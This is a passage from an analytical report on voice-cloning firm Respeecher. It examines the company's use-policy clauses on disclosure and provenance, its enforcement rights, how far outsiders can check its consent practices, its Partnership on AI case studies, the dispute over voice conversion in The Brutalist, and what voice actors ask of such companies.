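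Respeecher's use policy now has clauses that closely follow this part of the Act. Customers may not publish a deepfake without disclosing that it is artificial, "as may [be] required by the applicable legislation". They also may not put Respeecher's voices into an interactive service without telling users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

The deepfake clause requires a label only where legislation does, so a customer outside the EU whose local law requires none could publish an unlabelled deepfake without breaching it. The policy's separate bans on deception and impersonation would still apply. The clause on interactive services has no such qualification, so a company running an automated phone line in Texas must still make the disclosure to its callers.

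Another clause seems to come almost directly from the Act. It requires disclosure when customers use Respeecher's output in "text published to inform the public on matters of public interest". This probably applies to few customers, because Respeecher produces audio.

The ban on removing provenance marks also has practical problems. A sound editor who mixes a converted voice into a film may lose the metadata when exporting the soundtrack, and the policy makes no exception for ordinary production work. Someone who copies a clip from a social network has never agreed to the policy, so they can remove any remaining marks without breaching a contract with Respeecher.

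## Enforcement, outside checks and outside assessments

Once a customer has access to a voice, Respeecher has to rely on its contracts. These give the company strong powers over customers who misuse its technology, but hardly any obligation to use those powers.

### What Respeecher may do to a customer

Under its September 2026 use policy, Respeecher may monitor how customers use its services, suspend or end their access, and refer illegal use to the police. It may also reveal a customer's identity to someone who complains that the customer's material violates their rights, but only if the law requires this or a legal claim makes it necessary.

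The Marketplace terms of July 2024, apparently still the latest version, are more specific. Respeecher reserves the right to listen to users' recordings to limit abuse. After ending a customer's access for a breach, it may order them to take down the files they generated, wherever they distributed them, and it warns of legal action if they refuse. The customer can't remove copies that other people have saved, however.

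Suspension for breaking the use policy is immediate. The customer gets no opportunity to fix the problem and has no right to a refund or to the return of the account. A customer who hasn't paid gets a notice and at least thirty days. Immediate suspension makes sense for a scam in progress, where delay could allow more harm, but it is harsh on a customer whom Respeecher has misjudged, and the suspension clause includes no appeal.

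The content standards are so broad that misjudgements are quite possible. Customers may not use material that is "violent" or "offensive", or that is likely to "upset, embarrass, alarm, or annoy" anyone. Taken literally, these rules would exclude most horror films, yet Respeecher's website lists the horror studio Blumhouse as a client. The company presumably overlooks many technical violations, and customers can't tell from the policy which ones.

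The terms also protect Respeecher financially. If someone sues Respeecher because a customer broke the use policy, the customer must cover the company's losses, including reasonable legal fees. Respeecher is much more likely to recover this money from an established business than from a fraudster using a false name. The terms also limit Respeecher's liability under the agreement to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months.

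The Marketplace's rules on liability and file removal may not apply to Respeecher Space, which has separate terms.

### Rights without duties

Respeecher's contracts allow it to monitor customers, suspend accounts and call the police, but do not require it to do any of these. It could listen to every recording, a small sample or none and still comply with its contracts.

Nobody can tell from the contracts how much monitoring takes place, but companies have good reasons to write them this way. If Respeecher promised to catch all misuse, every scam it missed would be a breach of contract. Constant listening would also intrude on honest customers, some of whom are working on unreleased films.

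Suppose a production company commissions a clone of a retired radio presenter's voice and forges her signature on the consent form. She finds out when she hears the clone in an advertisement. Because she has no contract with Respeecher, she can't demand that it enforce the use policy. She can complain through the form on the ethics page, and Respeecher can then stop the work and stop serving the client, but the policy doesn't oblige it to do either.

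She could also ask Respeecher who the client was. The company might reasonably wait for a court order before answering, since the policy restricts when it may disclose a customer's identity. If she learned the client's name, she could sue under whatever privacy, publicity or fraud laws apply where she lives.

A claim against Respeecher would be less certain. She might argue that the company should have checked the signature, but the outcome would depend on local law and on what the staff had done. The limit on liability in a customer's contract wouldn't normally bind her, because she never agreed to it.

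### What an outsider can check

Respeecher's promise to mark its audio is the easiest to test, at least for signed metadata, because anyone can buy a conversion on the Marketplace and check the file.

Consent is much harder to check. The signed agreements are private, as contracts usually are, so outsiders depend on public statements by voice owners, their families and studios. Such statements are far more likely for a famous actor than for someone who voiced a corporate training video.

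Some systems make consent easier to test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, built a basic demonstration of a "voice consent gate", which it describes in *Voice Cloning with Consent*. The gate allows cloning only after the speaker explicitly says they agree. A tester could try to get past it with no consent, the wrong speaker or a spliced recording.

Respeecher's self-service products can't be tested in the same way, since customers can't upload a voice to clone. Testing its custom work would require someone to pose as a customer. They would request a clone with a consent form that the voice owner had agreed to leave unsigned or to disown, and see whether the staff noticed.

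Only Respeecher and the clients it turned away know which projects it has refused, and those clients have little reason to publicise a refusal. The company could publish the number of refusals and the reasons without naming anyone. Readers would also need to know what it counted as a refusal, because the total could otherwise include enquiries that never became serious requests.

Figures on punished misuse would also be hard to interpret on their own. Ten suspensions in a year, for example, could mean that customers rarely abuse the service or that Respeecher rarely looks. The figure would be more informative alongside counts of the recordings staff reviewed and the complaints they received. The use policy doesn't commit Respeecher to publishing any of these figures. Court records and police statements could reveal individual cases, but only if somebody traced the audio to Respeecher.

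The use policy discourages outside testing. Respeecher forbids customers to monitor its services with automated tools, or manually without written consent. It also bans material that is "likely to deceive any person". A researcher who submitted fake bank calls to see whether anyone intervened could therefore lose their account. An exemption for safety research would remove that risk without helping fraudsters.

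Respeecher responded to its reliance on what Bulakh called an "honor system" by working with other organisations on common standards. It joined the Digital Entertainment Group, an industry association, to lead a committee that aimed to write a code of conduct for companies using voice cloning. It also took part in weekly meetings of the Open Voice Network's privacy and security committee. This work may have improved the rules, but Bulakh describes drafting, discussion and public education, none of which involves an outsider inspecting Respeecher's consent forms.

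### The Partnership on AI's framework

The most developed of these collaborations is with the Partnership on AI, whose framework Respeecher has backed since 2023. *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* sets out voluntary recommendations for organisations that build, use or distribute synthetic media tools. It recommends that toolmakers publish restrictions on use and "seek to enforce" them. Respeecher has clearly published restrictions, but outsiders have much less evidence about enforcement.

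The Partnership compares the framework to a constitution rather than a set of laws, and it doesn't audit or certify its supporters. Instead, it asked each supporter for a yearly case study. Its website lists only one from Respeecher, in the group of case studies from March 2024. The Partnership may have relaxed the yearly requirement, since elsewhere on the site it describes requiring "an in-depth case study" from each of 18 supporters.

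In that case study, Respeecher presented consent and content moderation as its main ways of preventing misuse. According to the Partnership on AI, the company's greatest obstacle was telling audiences about a synthetic voice without breaking their immersion in the story. The framework explained how to disclose synthetic media responsibly, but not how to balance disclosure against the audience's experience.

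*From Principles to Practice* (Bulakh, 2024) is the company's own account of how it applied the framework. With business clients, Respeecher concentrates on consent from voice owners, while for the Marketplace it relies on clear labels and metadata about where a voice came from. Bulakh wrote that Respeecher gives creators labelling tools and helps them decide "how and when to disclose", which leaves much of the decision to the client in creative work.

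Leibowicz and Cardona (2024), in *From Principles to Practices*, analysed the first eleven case studies for the Partnership. They thought Respeecher had raised a real problem, and quoted its warning that labels "could disrupt narrative immersion or artistic expression". They still recommended labelling creative work by default, with a label that suits the work, because even an artistic project can mislead people unintentionally.

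They gave two examples from documentaries that disguised people's faces. In a BBC film about Alcoholics Anonymous, the narrator explained the technique at the start and captions identified the altered images. *Welcome to Chechnya* placed halos above the people whose faces the filmmakers had changed. The captions and halos are visual, and the filmmakers wanted viewers to know that they were protecting someone. Makers of dramas usually want viewers to forget the technique. A sentence in the credits could explain how the studio made Darth Vader's voice without interrupting the film, as a caption whenever he speaks would.

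Leibowicz and Cardona also acknowledged that critics often see voluntary commitments as a "facade of rigor", and that companies often use them to delay regulation. They wrote that the Partnership couldn't strictly mandate its guidelines but could insist on the case studies. They hoped the case studies would encourage supporters to follow the framework and give civil society something to hold them to.

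The strength of this defence depends on how detailed the reports are. Synthesia, an AI video company, described how it handled difficult material, including misleading videos about sexual health and cryptocurrency, so an outsider can disagree with its decisions. Leibowicz and Cardona's summary of Respeecher's approach is much more general. It mentions the company's devotion to creativity and its efforts to mitigate harm, but no project that the company refused or found difficult.

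The Partnership later made more demanding recommendations. *Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) recommended detailed policies with specific examples, regular compliance reports, clear appeal procedures and internal audits. It also suggested that organisations consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. Respeecher's use policy has a long list of prohibitions but no worked examples, appeal procedure or commitment to compliance reports.

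On consent, they advised asking even when the material is already public, and consulting relatives or estates when the person has died. By that standard, using Nixon's voice would have meant asking his estate, even though his broadcasts were public. The advice came years after the film, but it conflicts with the exception for politicians that Respeecher still had online in 2026.

### The dispute over *The Brutalist*

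Disclosure became a practical problem for Respeecher in January 2025, during the awards campaign for *The Brutalist*. The film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, told the trade publication RedShark News that he had fed his own voice into Respeecher's software to improve Adrien Brody's and Felicity Jones's Hungarian.

Many viewers were angry. HuffPost UK's *Brutalist Director Brady Corbet Responds To Intense Backlash* quoted one who compared Brody to a baseball player caught using steroids and added, "I feel lied to." The A.V. Club's *Machines triumph over art once again* mocked the filmmakers for giving in to the temptation of "not having to do your job".

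The director, Brady Corbet, replied that Brody's and Jones's performances were "completely their own". He said the actors had worked for months with a dialect coach, Tanera Marshall, and that the editors had used Respeecher only to refine certain vowels and letters in the Hungarian dialogue.

Reports differ on how much of the dialogue the editors changed. According to TheWrap's *'The Brutalist' Editor Admits Film Used AI*, Respeecher altered only the roughly two minutes in which Brody's character reads a letter aloud. But The Escapist quoted Jancsó as saying that most of the actors' Hungarian dialogue contained part of his voice. Both can be right only if the letter makes up most of that dialogue. Respeecher later wrote that it had adjusted "microscopic" sounds, but did not say how many lines contained them.

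Respeecher's *Adrien Brody & The Brutalist* (2025) describes both actors as "fully onboard", so the project apparently satisfied the company's most important rule, consent. But the actors' consent was not the main issue, and it could not resolve the objection of the viewer who felt lied to, because audiences are not part of that agreement.

Respeecher drew a similar lesson and now advises filmmakers to explain their use of voice conversion openly, with more than "a footnote in the credits". This doesn't conflict with its earlier worry about immersion, since an interview before the premiere doesn't interrupt the film.

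The company was less open about *Emilia Pérez*, another Oscar contender that year. Gold Radio's *The Brutalist director defends use of AI* reported that Respeecher said it was proud of its credit but didn't specify what it had done. Respeecher may have needed the studio's permission to say more. Viewers who wanted an explanation had to find an interview from the Cannes Film Festival, in which the film's re-recording mixer, Cyril Holtz, had already described blending the singer Camille's voice into that of the actress Karla Sofía Gascón to extend her upper range.

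Critics also worried about jobs. Jane Guyer Fujita, a dialect coach who teaches at New York University, said in Michigan Public's *Why an acting voice coach isn't angry* (2025) that *The Brutalist* seemed to have created extra work for Hungarian voice artists. She also thought Brody had prepared deeply, although she hadn't worked on the film or heard his original lines. Her argument depends on the details of this production, so it wouldn't support a studio that used the same software to avoid hiring Hungarian actors.

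In *AI & the Film Industry*, written for Duke University, Hannan (2026) cites a YouGov poll in which 48% of British respondents considered AI acceptable in filmmaking and 39% did not. More respondents supported than opposed barring films that use AI from major awards. Hannan proposes that the Motion Picture Association rate films by how much they use AI, alongside its existing age ratings.

With such a rating, viewers would know about a film's use of AI before they bought a ticket, without a label on screen. Studios would also have to report what they had changed, which might have prevented the confusion over *The Brutalist*. But a single scale would work poorly for voices. Correcting two minutes of vowels and recreating a dead actor's entire part might both count as a small share of a film, although the second raises much more serious questions of consent.

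### What voice actors ask for

Voice actors are concerned about who may use their recordings and for what. *fAIr Voices*, a pledge from the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), asks companies for assurances on training, consent, control, compensation, security and sourcing. On control, it calls for actors to have a reasonable say over the kinds of work their synthetic voices perform, with limits agreed in advance.

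Respeecher is not among the listed companies. The pledge is voluntary, so its absence doesn't show that it refused to sign or would fail to meet the terms. Voice123, which offered its members early access to Respeecher's technology, is on the list. Voice123 says it makes every new client with a text-to-speech project follow a questionnaire that NAVA wrote.

Some signatories publish details that Respeecher leaves out of its public rules. Ethovox, a voice-cloning company, lets actors approve uses customer by customer and project by project, and publishes a rate of $563 for the first hour of recording. Actors can also read its withdrawal terms before they record: they can end the agreement with thirty days' notice, but customers who already hold a licence may keep using the voice.
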